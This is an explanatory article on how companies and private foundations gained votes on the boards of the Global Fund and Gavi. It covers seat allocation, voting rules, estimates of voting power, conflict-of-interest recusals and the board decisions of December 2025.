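# Company and Foundation Votes on the Boards of the Global Fund and Gavi

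## What the Global Fund and Gavi are, and how companies and foundations gained votes

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, are organisations in Geneva that collect money from governments and private donors and spend it on health in poorer countries. The Global Fund pays for work against the three diseases in its name, and Gavi pays for vaccines. Gavi's board first met in 1999 and the Global Fund's in 2002. Companies and private foundations vote alongside governments on both boards, which decide strategy and spending. At the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, only member states have a vote. Supporters of giving companies and foundations votes argue that it brings in money and know-how that governments lack. Critics answer that it lets sellers and wealthy donors help decide where public money goes.

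### What they pay for

Countries apply to the Global Fund for grants. A panel of independent experts reviews the applications, the Board approves the funding, and the permanent staff, called the Secretariat, negotiate and sign the agreements. Malaria grants, for example, pay for bed nets and preventive drugs. A country that receives and spends money from either organisation is called an implementing country.

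Donors give in replenishments, periodic rounds in which they pledge money for the next funding period. In its latest round, the Global Fund sought $18 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to BusinessLIVE's *Global health bodies could team up more to tackle US-led funding crisis* (2025), but it had pledges of only $12.64 billion when its Board met in February 2026. A press release carried in allAfrica's *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64 Billion* lists $10.78 billion of that sum for grants to countries and $260 million for "catalytic investments" such as wider access to new health products and more manufacturing in the regions that need them. Private-sector donors contributed another $306 million for the catalytic investments alone. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*, calls the $5.36 billion gap unprecedented.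 Dybul, who had led the Global Fund once before and was named its head again in October 2026, must now deal with it.

A government that wants to add a vaccine to its routine programme asks Gavi to pay for it. An independent committee judges whether the country can manage one more vaccine, and if it can, Gavi pays for the vaccine and the shipping. Countries may buy the vaccines themselves, but *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) explains that nearly all of them leave it to UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which buys only vaccines that meet WHO's quality standards. UNICEF can therefore combine many small orders into very large ones. A decision by Gavi to support a new vaccine can open a market in dozens of countries at once, which is why the manufacturers' seats on Gavi's board matter so much.

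There are 57 of those countries, all with low or lower-middle incomes, according to Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026). By its own count, Gavi helps to vaccinate more than half the world's children. More than 73 million children were immunised in 2025, according to its annual report, as summarised in allAfrica's *Vaccines Deliver Over U.S.$30 Billion in Economic Benefits for Lower-Income Countries* (2026). The countries paid a record $301 million towards their vaccines that year. In *The Gavi Leap has reached an inflection point*, Gavi's chief executive, Nishtar (2026), expected deliveries to reach one billion vaccines in a single calendar year.

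Gavi is short of money too. At a summit in Brussels in 2025, it secured just over $9 billion towards a budget of $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030, as The Guardian Nigeria's *Gavi Alliance secures over $9b for immunisation* reported. Donor Tracker (2026) found that the pledges included earlier commitments, which made up $217 million of Germany's $682 million and $136 million of Norway's $629 million. In October 2026, Gavi had still not met its target.

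### Swiss foundations, not treaty bodies

The Global Fund and Gavi are non-profit foundations under Swiss law, a form that an ordinary Swiss charity might take, and neither was created by treaty. The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) place it on the commercial register in Geneva and under the federal authority that supervises foundations. The statutes of Gavi (2018) do the same for Gavi, whose initial capital as a foundation was 50,000 Swiss francs.

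A foundation of this kind has no member states or general assembly. The board is the highest organ, and the founding documents determine its seats. The Global Fund's Board may amend the bylaws at any time, and Gavi's may amend its statutes if it submits the change to the supervisory authority. No parliament has to ratify these changes. A treaty body would normally have to persuade its member states to rewrite the treaty before it could give a drug company a vote, so setting up the Global Fund and Gavi as foundations made it much easier to give companies votes.

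Both organisations nevertheless have some of the standing of a treaty body. Various governments recognise the Global Fund as an international organisation. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse et GAVI Alliance* (2009), signed that June, recognises Gavi's international legal personality. The agreement came with the privileges and immunities that Switzerland normally grants to intergovernmental organisations. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Federal Council concludes a Host Country Agreement with the GAVI Alliance* (2009) gives the government's reasons: Gavi's tasks were essentially those of a state, and the public sector predominated in its representation and financing.

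American tax law treats Gavi as the equivalent of a public charity, which makes it easy for private foundations to give to it. According to Gavi's *Governance and legal structures*, a foundation that gives to such a body does not have to check for itself that the recipient spends the money on charitable purposes, a duty that otherwise involves a lot of reporting and legal work.

### How vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation joined Gavi's board

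By the late 1990s progress in childhood immunisation was stalling, and the poorest countries suffered most. Children in rich countries were getting expensive new vaccines that poorer governments could not afford. In March 1998 the World Bank called a summit of international organisations, foundations, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and the chief executives of vaccine companies. One participant represented the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), the trade body of the large drug companies. Klabbers reports that this participant asked why companies should put hundreds of millions of dollars into an AIDS vaccine "when there isn't anyone even buying existing vaccines for use in developing countries".

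The complaint was a reasonable description of the problem, although the industry making it stood to gain from a subsidised market, and the summit accepted it. The participants concluded that the best remedy was to get countries to use existing vaccines that cost too much or were too low a priority for health services struggling with basic childhood infections.

Gavi's *How an Audacious Idea Led to a Healthier Generation* explains the founders' reasoning: the problem lay in the market, so manufacturers had to be part of the solution. The founders wanted manufacturers to understand how large the market in poorer countries could be, and that many cheap doses might be worth more to them than a few expensive ones. This is Gavi's flattering account of its own history, but it fits the sequence of events.

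After the summit, the Rockefeller Foundation, WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank formed task forces, and participants at a meeting in March 1999 proposed a global vaccine alliance. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, the 34 participants at a conference in Bellagio, Italy, that year set up a provisional board, or "proto-board". The foundation immediately contributed $500,000.

Bill and Melinda Gates had become interested in vaccines, but they wanted measurable results and did not want their gift to replace government money. Their foundation told the partners that it might give the new alliance $750 million, an unprecedented sum in global health, and invited them to a proto-board meeting in mid-1999. The alliance's own budget was small by comparison, at about $3.15 million for the first 18 months, according to the minutes in Gavi (1999). The minutes also record a two-year appointment for Tore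 Godal as interim executive secretary and an offer from UNICEF of office space in Geneva. The proto-board also endorsed plans for a separate Children's Vaccine Fund.

The first formal Board met at UNICEF's offices in New York on 28 October 1999, chaired by WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland. According to the meeting record (Gavi, 1999), Brundtland set three goals: to raise immunisation coverage, to narrow the gap between the vaccines that rich and poor children received, and to secure research on diseases such as malaria and HIV. The alliance probably could not have pursued the last two without vaccine companies. The pharmaceutical industry had a place on the Board from that first meeting, as did the Gates Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation, donor governments, developing countries, and research and technical agencies. The Gates Foundation had offered the $750 million over five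 years that summer, but it did not sign the grant until a month after the meeting, so it had its seat before it was bound to pay.

Gavi's creation met opposition amid old rivalries among the international agencies, and the decision to give vaccine makers seats on its board was also controversial.

In those years, though, the industry's vote counted for less than it does now, because Gavi had two boards. Manufacturers sat on the alliance's board, which set strategy. An American charity, at first called the Global Fund for Children's Vaccines but unrelated to the Global Fund, received the Gates grant and paid for the vaccines. Its own board, whose members served as private individuals, made the funding decisions. Klabbers writes that conflicts of interest were relatively rare on the alliance's board because its decisions had no direct financial consequences for its members.

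In 2009 the two boards merged into one to govern the new Swiss foundation, and Gavi's staff stopped being UNICEF employees. From then on, manufacturers sat on the body that spends the money. The merger did more than the original 1999 invitation to create the conflict of interest that critics object to, and it forced Gavi to work out when company members should stand aside. The industry's single seat had also become two over time, one for manufacturers in industrialised countries and one for those in developing countries.

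### How the Global Fund gave business and foundations a vote

Political leaders played a larger part in starting the Global Fund than in starting Gavi. In April 2001, at a summit of African leaders in Abuja, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for a global fund against AIDS and other infectious diseases, and for spending of $7 billion to $10 billion a year. The UN General Assembly backed the idea at a special session on AIDS in June. In July the G8, a group of seven large industrial democracies and Russia, committed about $1.3 billion at its meeting in Genoa. The Gates Foundation had pledged $100 million by then, but governments supplied most of the Global Fund's first money, whereas the foundation had supplied most of Gavi's.

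A working group of governments, UN agencies, NGOs and private-sector representatives drew up the Global Fund's rules in the second half of 2001, and the Board first met in January 2002. The Board then had 18 votes, including one for business and one for private foundations. People living with the three diseases had a seat but did not gain a vote until later.

Gavi was the obvious precedent for the Global Fund. It had been running for two years, and researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had already assessed its work. id21's *Leading by example* (2002) summarized their findings as lessons for the Global Fund within months of the fund's first Board meeting.

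The bylaws give no reason for the business and foundation seats. When the Board cannot agree and has to vote, it divides into two groups of ten, with business and foundations in the donor governments' group and NGOs and affected communities in the implementing countries' group. This grouping suggests that companies and foundations were seen chiefly as sources of money, which fits the organisation's stated purpose to "attract, leverage and invest additional resources". The Global Fund's web page *Board* gives a broader explanation, citing partnership and shared responsibility among everyone with a leading part in fighting the three diseases.

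This argument for giving business as a whole a seat is less specific than the one that brought vaccine makers into Gavi. Gavi's founders needed those companies to make particular products at lower prices.

### The two boards today

Most seats belong to constituencies, each a group of governments or organisations that shares one seat and chooses who fills it. Global Fund's *Constituencies* lists one donor seat shared by Canada, Switzerland and Australia, and another shared by the European Commission, Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain. France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States each have their own seat. Implementing countries share seats by region. At Gavi, donor governments form groups around five "anchor donors", and implementing countries form five clusters.

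| Kind of seat | Global Fund votes | Gavi votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donor governments | 8 | 5 |
| Implementing-country governments | 7 | 5 |
| International agencies | None | 3 (WHO, UNICEF, World Bank) |
| Companies | 1 (business in general) | 2 (vaccine makers) |
| Private foundations | 1 (shared) | 1 (Gates Foundation) |
| NGOs, civil society and affected communities | 3 | 1 |
| Research and technical institutes | None | 1 |
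| Unaffiliated individuals | None | 9 |
| **Total votes** | **20** | **27** |
| Members without a vote | 8 (Chair, Vice-Chair, Executive Director, WHO, UNAIDS, World Bank, other partner organisations, smaller public donors) | 1 (chief executive) |

Business and foundations have two of the 20 votes at the Global Fund (10 per cent) and three of the 27 at Gavi (11 per cent). The important difference between the boards is who may fill those seats.

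Gavi's two company seats go to makers of the vaccines it buys. IFPMA fills one, and the Developing Countries Vaccine Manufacturers Network (DCVMN), whose members include large Indian producers, fills the other. Under DCVMN (2021), the network must choose the chief executive or a senior vice-president of a member company, so a working vaccine executive holds the vote rather than an official of the trade body. In June 2026 Gavi's Governance Committee recommended Mahima Datla, who runs the Indian vaccine maker Biological E, for a term to June 2029 (Gavi, 2026).

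The committee has little say over such choices. Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020) require it to nominate the person a constituency picks, unless that person doesn't meet the minimum criteria or the constituency broke its own selection rules. A constituency can also leave its seat empty for a while. IFPMA's seat was vacant in December 2025, when the committee proposed a new member (Gavi, 2025).

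The Global Fund's bylaws provide for "one representative of the private sector" on the board and let the private sector decide how to choose that person. Drug companies are eligible for the seat, but it isn't reserved for them. A mining company with workers in malarial regions is equally eligible under the bylaws.

Governments and international agencies hold 15 of the Global Fund's 20 votes. At Gavi they hold 13 of 27, just under half. The Swiss government's 2009 remark about the weight of the public sector is true of Gavi's 18 representative seats, where those 13 are a clear majority, but not of the whole voting board. The other nine voting members are unaffiliated, meaning they sit as individuals and represent no organisation. Their seats seem to come from the old American charity, whose board also consisted of private individuals. Gavi describes these members as having no professional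 association with its work and values them for skills in areas such as investment, auditing and fundraising. The Board itself appoints them, on the Governance Committee's nomination.

The foundation seats differ as much as the company seats do. Private foundations share one vote at the Global Fund and decide among themselves who casts it. Gavi's statutes name only one foundation, the Gates Foundation (under its older name, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation). Gavi's board rules class it as an "Eligible Organisation", along with WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank, and each of the four keeps its seat until it gives notice that it no longer wants the seat.

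Donor governments can lose their seats on Gavi's board. The United States held one of the five donor seats in 2025 but had lost it by January 2026. *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding* (Ravelo, 2026) quotes a Gavi spokesperson as explaining that donors allot their seats among themselves according to what each has committed for the current strategy period, and that the United States had not yet pledged. Gavi's statutes do not make the Gates Foundation's seat conditional on such commitments.

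## How the two boards vote and handle conflicts of interest

Both boards try to reach consensus and vote only when that fails. The voting rules still matter, because members who know they could block a proposal can bargain over its contents. The Global Fund counts votes in two separate groups, and a few members of either group can stop a motion. Gavi counts all its votes together, but members with a stake in a decision generally lose their vote on it. Gavi's conflict-of-interest rules therefore limit the companies more than its voting rules do.

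### The Global Fund's double majority

Article 7.6 of the Global Fund's bylaws allows any voting member to call for a vote once "all practical efforts" to reach consensus have failed. The Board then votes in its two groups of ten. The donor group includes business and foundations, and the implementer group includes NGOs and affected communities. A motion passes only if two-thirds of the members present in each group vote for it.

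At full attendance, a motion needs seven of the ten votes in each group to reach two-thirds. The blocking minority, the smallest number of votes that can defeat a motion, is therefore four from either group. A motion supported by sixteen of the twenty members would fail if the four opponents were all in the same group.

Business and foundations together hold two of the four votes needed to block a motion, so they would have to win over two donor governments. They have less power to pass a motion, because four members of the implementer group can block it even if all ten members of the donor group support it. The rule counts members present, so a member who attends but abstains has the same effect as one who votes no.

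The Board can also act on a no-objection basis, for instance by e-mail. A motion then passes unless four members of one group object, and silence counts as consent if members had proper notice. The bylaws make a motion not to fund something harder to block. It passes unless four members of each group object, so stopping it takes eight objectors, compared with four for a grant. In both cases, business and foundations can supply half of the objections needed from the donor group.

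The Board needs at least six members of each group, plus the Chair or Vice-Chair, to do business. The Chair and Vice-Chair have no vote, but they can make urgent decisions for the whole Board between meetings. If they disagree, the Chair decides. The two posts alternate between the groups every three years.

### How often the private seats could decide a vote

The Banzhaf measure, a common measure of voting power, is how often a single seat would change the result if every member were equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others.

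Suppose that all twenty members vote. The business seat decides the donor group's result only when exactly six of the other nine members vote yes, which happens in 84 of 512 possible combinations. The donor group's result in turn matters only if the implementer group approves the motion, with at least seven of its ten members in favour. That happens in 176 of 1,024 combinations. The chance that the business seat decides the whole vote is therefore:

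(84/512) × (176/1,024) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 per cent

Every other seat has the same chance. If the business and foundation members always vote together, they decide the donor group's result whenever five or six of the other eight members vote yes, which happens in 84 of the 256 possible combinations of votes. Multiplying 84/256 by the same 176/1,024 gives a chance of 5.6 per cent.

Absences change these figures unevenly, because two-thirds of the members present is often not a whole number. The table assumes that both private members attend and all ten implementer group members vote.

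| Donor-group members present | Yes votes needed | Votes that block | One private seat decides | Both together decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 5.4% | 10.7% |

The blocking minority stays at four when one donor government is absent but falls to three when two are absent, so business and foundations then need only one ally. But their chance of deciding the vote is the same as at full attendance, because six votes out of eight are about as hard to get as seven out of ten.

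The bylaws do not settle how to count a member who is present but recused, meaning withdrawn from a vote, and sometimes from the discussion, because of an interest in the result. Suppose the business member is recused and the other nine members of the donor group split six to three in favour. If the business member has left the room and no longer counts as present, six of nine is exactly two-thirds and the group approves the motion. If the member stays and counts as present, the motion needs seven votes and fails. The recusal then has the same effect as a no vote, which defeats its purpose.

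The coin-toss assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Under it, the Board would pass only about 3 per cent of motions, whereas real boards mostly vote on proposals that staff and committees have prepared and that most members already favour. If each member instead has a four-in-five chance of voting yes, the Board passes 77 per cent of motions, a single private seat decides about 15 per cent of votes, and the two private seats together decide about 39 per cent. The voting rule is the same in both calculations, but the results depend heavily on how members are assumed to vote, so the 5.6 per cent figure is a poor measure of how much power business and foundations have in practice.

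The measure also leaves out the relationships between members. Donor governments with similar policies tend to vote alike, and a member can change a motion long before the vote by persuading others or helping to draft it. It leaves out money too, so by this measure the business seat has as much power as the United States government's seat. The calculation shows only that the two private seats have no formal veto but are close enough to one that donor governments have a reason to listen to them.

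### Gavi's single count

Gavi's voting rule is in Article 15 of its statutes, reproduced in its *Review of Statutes and By-Laws* (2017). A quorum is a majority of the voting members. The Board must make "all reasonable efforts" to reach consensus, and if it can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Gavi revised its statutes in 2020, but its *Revision of Statutes and Introduction of Operating Procedures* (2020) does not list Article 15 among the main changes. Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* for the July 2026 meeting still gives the quorum as 14.

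If all 27 voting members of Gavi's board take part, a motion needs 18 votes to pass, so ten members can block it. By this measure the private seats at Gavi are weaker, because the two manufacturers and the Gates Foundation would supply three of those ten votes, whereas business and foundations supply two of the four needed to block a motion at the Global Fund.

The Banzhaf measure gives the opposite result. If every member voted by coin toss, a single Gavi seat would decide about 4.7 per cent of votes, and the two manufacturers voting together would decide about 9.3 per cent. Gavi's Board is larger, but a motion there has to pass only one count of votes, so close votes are more common. Neither figure accounts for recusals, which remove the manufacturers' votes from many of the decisions that matter most to them.

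Gavi's "present and voting" rule also avoids the Global Fund's difficulty with recusals. A Gavi member who recuses themselves is not counted, so the motion needs two-thirds of the remaining votes.

A single member has much more power outside meetings. Gavi's operating procedures let the Board decide in writing only if every voting member approves within a set period of at least eight business days. One company executive could therefore block such a decision by not replying. The Board can also approve its accounts, minutes and most appointments on a no-objection basis, where one objection is enough to block approval, compared with four at the Global Fund. This probably has little practical effect, since the Board can take up the same matter at its next meeting.

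The Board can remove a member by a vote of three-quarters of the remaining members, and the member's constituency then chooses the successor. If the Board removes a vaccine executive, the manufacturers therefore keep the seat.

Under Article 15, board members also need not take decisions that conflict with the rules and policies of the organisation that sent them. This is a sensible protection for a WHO official, whose agency answers to its member states, but it covers every organisation that provides a member, including companies.

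### Who fills the company seats

The working procedures of DCVMN, the network of developing-country vaccine makers, date from 2013 and were amended in 2014. They allow a full member to join the network's Gavi constituency if it supplies WHO-approved vaccines that Gavi already funds or is developing vaccines that Gavi expects to fund.

The network's executive committee chooses the Board member by agreement. It also picks an alternate, who must come from a different company and who attends and votes when the member can't. The alternate's company has priority for the main seat when the term ends. The term is normally three years, but the network can extend it if no other company puts forward a candidate.

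The Board member is supposed to present the opinion the constituency has endorsed, not just one company's view. The member also shares Board papers with all the companies in the constituency, unless the papers are confidential or otherwise sensitive. Companies then pass the papers on internally, and the procedures warn them not to share documents where doing so might raise problems under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The seat therefore gives a whole group of suppliers early knowledge of what their largest customer is considering, an advantage that recusal doesn't remove.

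Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2025) lists the people who held the seats in December 2025. Sai Prasad, an executive director of the Indian company Bharat Biotech, represented DCVMN. IFPMA's main seat was vacant, but its alternate, Joan Benson, attended the December meeting. She was an executive director at the American company Merck, responsible for vaccine policy and partnerships. At that meeting, the Board appointed Nick Lagunowich to the vacant seat from January 2026. IFPMA would have lost its right to the seat if it had named nobody for more than a year, unless the Board waived the rule.

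The Global Fund's bylaws let the private sector choose its own representative and add only that the Board may set minimum standards for members. Terms normally last two years. The bylaws do not require the representative to hold a senior post, or the alternate to come from a different company.

### From leaving the room to staying silent

After Gavi's two boards merged in 2009, members disagreed about what counted as a conflict of interest. Gian Luca Burci, then WHO's legal counsel, wrote that year that international organisations were reluctant to have their official mandates treated as corporate interests (cited in Klabbers). Many of their representatives seem to have believed that only organisations that could make a profit could have a conflict.

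In 2011 the Board acted on a view close to that one. Before discussing whether to pay for vaccines against diseases it had not yet covered, it asked the manufacturers' members and their delegations to leave the room. They missed both the discussion and the decision.

The manufacturers thought this unduly harsh, and they had two reasonable arguments. The first was that they knew things the Board needed to know, such as how long it takes to start producing a vaccine. The second was that others also had an interest, since implementing countries stood to receive the vaccines, donors would have to pay for them, and the agencies might get extra work. The second argument did apply to the agencies, which could receive money from Gavi for their work, but it is weaker for implementing countries. A government that wants a vaccine for its children is pursuing Gavi's purpose, while a company that wants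 to sell one also has shareholders to consider.

The following year, the manufacturers gave up their seat on the Executive Committee, a smaller body that made urgent decisions between Board meetings. They had held one of its twelve seats since 2008. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012) reports that they decided not to seek reappointment, and that Gavi's chair, Dagfinn Høybråten, called this a "voluntary move" that would simplify decisions. At the time, members with even a perceived conflict had to withdraw from discussion and voting on sensitive items. Because the committee handled commercially sensitive business, a manufacturer must often have been unable to take part. The Board abolished the committee in June 2017, according to Gavi (2017).

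Gavi later relaxed the rule on leaving the room. When similar questions about new vaccines came up, manufacturers could stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. Klabbers describes how Gavi gradually extended this treatment to any organisation that might receive money as a result of a decision. The rule then also covered the agencies, many of which had thought it suitable only for businesses.

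### How the present rules work

Gavi's *Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* (2020) covers actual, potential and perceived conflicts. A member has an interest if the member, a relative or an organisation to which either is directly linked could benefit from a decision. Members must declare their interests when they join, at the start of every year, and whenever a new one arises. In 2025, for example, one unaffiliated member declared that a stepdaughter worked at Pfizer's British company. Someone who moves from one organisation on the Board to another counts as having an interest in the former employer for twelve months.

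Gavi's *Guidance and Procedure Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* explains what happens when a grant or programme would benefit a member's own organisation. The chair first announces which members have an interest, and any the chair overlooks must speak up. Staff then present the proposal. Each member with a conflict may make one statement, then must stay silent in the room while the others discuss the proposal. The chair can send members with a conflict out during the vote. The minutes record that they did not take part.

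The guidance is stricter for contracts. If a member's business partner is bidding for one, for example, the member must leave for the whole discussion and the vote, although the chair may invite a statement from the member first. If only the main representative of a constituency has a conflict, the alternate can take over and vote. This does not help manufacturers much when a decision affects the whole vaccine market, because the alternate's company usually has an interest too.

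As an exception, representatives of implementing countries may speak and vote on decisions that bring their governments money, unless the decision specifically concerns programmes in the representative's own country. Without this exception, they would have to stand aside from most of Gavi's spending decisions, leaving those decisions to donors and unaffiliated members.

The chair of the meeting rules on each conflict-of-interest case, and a member can appeal to the Governance Committee, which also drafts the conflict policy and monitors compliance with it. The vaccine industry holds one seat on the committee and the Gates Foundation holds another. Neither can control a committee of about a dozen people, but the companies have a say in applying the rules that restrict them. It would be stricter to have only unaffiliated members hear appeals.

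The Global Fund's bylaws contain no comparable procedure. They leave standards of conduct to separate policies and codes, which the Board's Ethics and Governance Committee oversees. The bylaws themselves impose only a general duty on members, who represent their constituencies but must act "in good faith in the best interests of the Global Fund". The bylaws don't specify what a member should do when those two obligations conflict, and they contain no special rules for the business seat.

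### The vote on guaranteed vaccines in December 2025

A decision at Gavi's Board meeting of 3 and 4 December 2025 shows how far recusals can change the balance of votes. Because money was short, Gavi was about to give each country a fixed vaccine budget for 2026 to 2030. Part (b) of Decision 11 set the list of vaccines Gavi would guarantee within those budgets, including those against rotavirus, pneumococcal disease, measles, yellow fever and human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. Other vaccines would have to compete for a smaller, discretionary sum, so manufacturers stood to gain substantially from having their vaccines on the list.

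The minutes in Gavi (2025) record seven recusals on part (b). WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, civil society and the research institutes stood aside from the whole of Decision 11, and the two manufacturers stood aside from part (b) only. That left at most 20 of the 27 votes:

| Seats | Votes on the full Board | Votes left on Decision 11(b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaffiliated members | 9 | 9 |
| Donor governments | 5 | 5 |
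| Implementing-country governments | 5 | 5 |
| Gates Foundation | 1 | 1 |
| WHO, UNICEF and World Bank | 3 | 0 |
| Vaccine manufacturers | 2 | 0 |
| Civil society | 1 | 0 |
| Research and technical institutes | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **20** |

The number of available votes was probably 19, because neither the member nor the alternate for English-speaking African countries attended. With either 19 or 20 votes, seven members could have blocked the decision, so the nine unaffiliated members could have blocked it alone, which they can't do when all 27 members vote. The minutes give no vote count, and the Board may well have agreed without one.

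The manufacturers' recusals were not entirely consistent. They stood aside from part (a) of Decision 10, which set the scope and pace of several vaccine programmes, including malaria. The minutes do not record them as standing aside from part (d) of Decision 11, although it limited how far countries could expand malaria vaccination with money from their discretionary budgets. The minutes also list Prasad among those who recused themselves, but the attendance list marks Prasad as absent. DCVMN's alternate, Iin Susanti, was there, so the minutes may have used the name of the seat's usual holder. These discrepancies are small, but people outside Gavi have to rely on these records to check that the rules work.

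The minutes do not name the Gates Foundation in a recusal from Decision 11(b) or any other decision at the meeting, though they do say in general terms that members stood aside from committee appointments for which they or their organisations had supplied candidates. The policy helps to explain why the foundation was not listed with the others recused on Decision 11(b). The agencies, civil society and the research institutes can receive Gavi's money, and manufacturers can earn it through sales, whereas the foundation mainly gives money. But the foundation also finances vaccine makers. Klabbers mentions an Indian company that received technical support that the foundation paid for and then supplied Gavi with a cheaper vaccine. The policy defines an interest to include direct links to an organisation that might benefit "in any manner", which, read broadly, might cover such a relationship.

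Manufacturers can still join discussions on matters they do not vote on. When the Board discussed the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator at the same meeting, manufacturers warned that companies sharing their technology might withdraw if Gavi's purchasing favoured only the lowest prices. They then stood aside while the Board added tuberculosis, mpox and respiratory syncytial virus to the priorities of the scheme, which supports vaccine production in Africa. They also stood aside from the vote that let countries choose newer HPV vaccines, which protect against more strains of the virus.

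Gavi's strategy for influencing vaccine markets was also on the agenda, but only for guidance, so there was no vote from which anyone could recuse themselves. Industry representatives urged Gavi to consider rising costs and preserve incentives for innovation, and asked for close consultation if suppliers were likely to leave the market. Gavi's staff promised to stay in close dialogue with industry as they finished the strategy. A company that wants to influence Gavi's policy may gain more from discussing a draft than from voting on the final version.

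### Which committees include manufacturers

At the same meeting the Board appointed the members of its committees for 2026. The Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee matters most for prices because it approves commercially sensitive decisions as Gavi carries out its purchasing strategy. Under Gavi's operating procedures, it is the only committee that can make decisions for the Board, while the others only advise.

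The committee's charter gives manufacturers no seat. Only appointed members may attend its meetings, and they must keep its papers confidential, so company representatives on the Board do not see them. The committee decides by a simple majority of those present and entitled to vote, while the Board needs two-thirds. Besides the chief executive, who has no vote, the Board appointed 13 people to the committee in December 2025, including the Gates Foundation's Board member, Greg Widmyer. The foundation holds one of 13 places on the committee that takes Gavi's most sensitive commercial decisions, compared with one of 27 votes on the Board.

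Manufacturers do sit on committees that deal with other business. Julie Hamra, IFPMA's new alternate, joined the Governance Committee, and Prasad joined the Investment Committee for a term ending at the end of June 2026. DCVMN's working procedures also provide for a delegate to the Programme and Policy Committee, who can come from any company in the constituency with a good understanding of vaccine investment strategy. That committee recommended changes to the market strategy before the strategy reached the Board, and its chair led the group that designed the country vaccine budgets.

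## The case for giving companies and foundations a vote

Supporters of giving companies and foundations a vote argue that companies know things that buyers don't, that organisations are more likely to carry out decisions they helped to make, that seats attract money and skills, and that other members can watch a wealthy funder more easily if it sits on the board. They think the votes are worth having even though manufacturers on Gavi's Board lose theirs on many of the decisions that affect their sales, and business has only one vote in twenty at the Global Fund.

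Many of the people who make this case have worked for the two organisations, so they know how the boards work but also have reasons to view them favourably. José Manuel Barroso, after five years as chair of Gavi's Board, said in a Gavi statement that its public-private model was "fit for purpose" and could be a blueprint for future initiatives. *Multilateral paralysis is harming global health* (2026), a World Economic Forum article from Gavi's leadership, recommends copying the model where possible because many traditional international institutions are paralysed, though it does not discuss board votes. Lidén (2013), who was the Global Fund's communications director from 2003 to 2012, gives a detailed and mostly favourable history of both organisations in *The Grand Decade for Global Health*. A former legal director of Gavi wrote the chapter in Klabbers.

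### What manufacturers know

A buyer can see the price a company offers but has much more trouble finding out what a vaccine costs to make, how long a new production line would take to build, or how close the company is to abandoning a product. If Gavi misjudges any of these, countries may plan vaccination programmes without enough vaccine to carry them out. Manufacturers made this point when they objected to their exclusion in 2011.

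The history of malaria drugs shows how such knowledge can change a plan. By 1995 the 15 largest drug companies had almost stopped research on tropical diseases. Two years later the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and WHO invited company heads to discuss the problem. Lidén describes a proposal, supported by several industry figures, for companies to pool their research in one facility. Most of the chief executives rejected it because they foresaw large capital costs and no way to withdraw. A working group then proposed a publicly backed investor that would fund the most promising drug projects. Companies also worried that if WHO ran it, politics would make it hard to stop paying for failed trials. The Medicines for Malaria Venture was therefore set up as an independent Swiss foundation, with drug companies on its board and a separate scientific committee to choose projects.

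But the companies gave most of this advice before the venture had a board, and critics of company votes can point to other useful advice that companies could have given without a board seat. In Gavi's first decade, prices fell less than its founders had hoped. Klabbers reports that industry was among those who told an outside evaluation in 2010 that Gavi "could have done much more" to influence the market. Gavi then adopted a more active purchasing strategy, with tools such as guaranteed order volumes.

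France and other governments launched Unitaid in 2006 to influence medicine markets. Lidén lists seats on its board for governments, NGOs, foundations and WHO, but none for companies. Even without company seats, Unitaid has lowered some prices and encouraged production of new drug formulations, according to Lidén.

Supporters reply that a board can ignore an adviser or stop inviting one, whereas a voting member has a right to attend. The 2011 dispute, which ended with manufacturers readmitted, gives this reply some support, because an outside adviser would have had less standing to object. Yet a non-voting seat, such as those WHO and the World Bank already hold at the Global Fund, would also give companies the Board's papers and a right to speak. The information argument is therefore a strong reason to have manufacturers at meetings but a fairly weak one for letting them vote.

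### The market debate of December 2025

Gavi's discussion of its market strategy in December 2025 is a good test of what manufacturers contribute, because it dealt with the matters they claim to understand best. Gavi's director of market shaping, Dominic Hein, asked the Board for guidance on priorities for 2026 to 2030. Market shaping means using pooled purchasing, guarantees and information to influence a product's price, supply and number of manufacturers.

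Manufacturers had good reason to be nervous. Gavi had cut its plans to fit a $10 billion budget, and nearly 90 per cent of its vaccine money would go into the new country budgets, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*. Countries would have more freedom to choose their vaccines, making it harder for each company to predict demand for its own. A company may leave the market if it expects too few orders, and it pays for factory capacity it can't use if it expects too many.

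Besides warning about rising costs and departing suppliers, industry representatives raised concerns about complicated regulation and vaccine hesitancy, according to Gavi's minutes. They also questioned whether Gavi's contingency fund was large enough and still suited the reduced plans.

Other members noticed some of the same problems. Several thought pressure for low prices might make it hard to keep diverse suppliers, and members described uncertain demand as a significant risk. One pointed out that switching to a cheaper vaccine takes time and money, and that a country may have good reasons to keep the product it already uses. The Board would probably have discussed the conflict between low prices and secure supply even without a manufacturer present.

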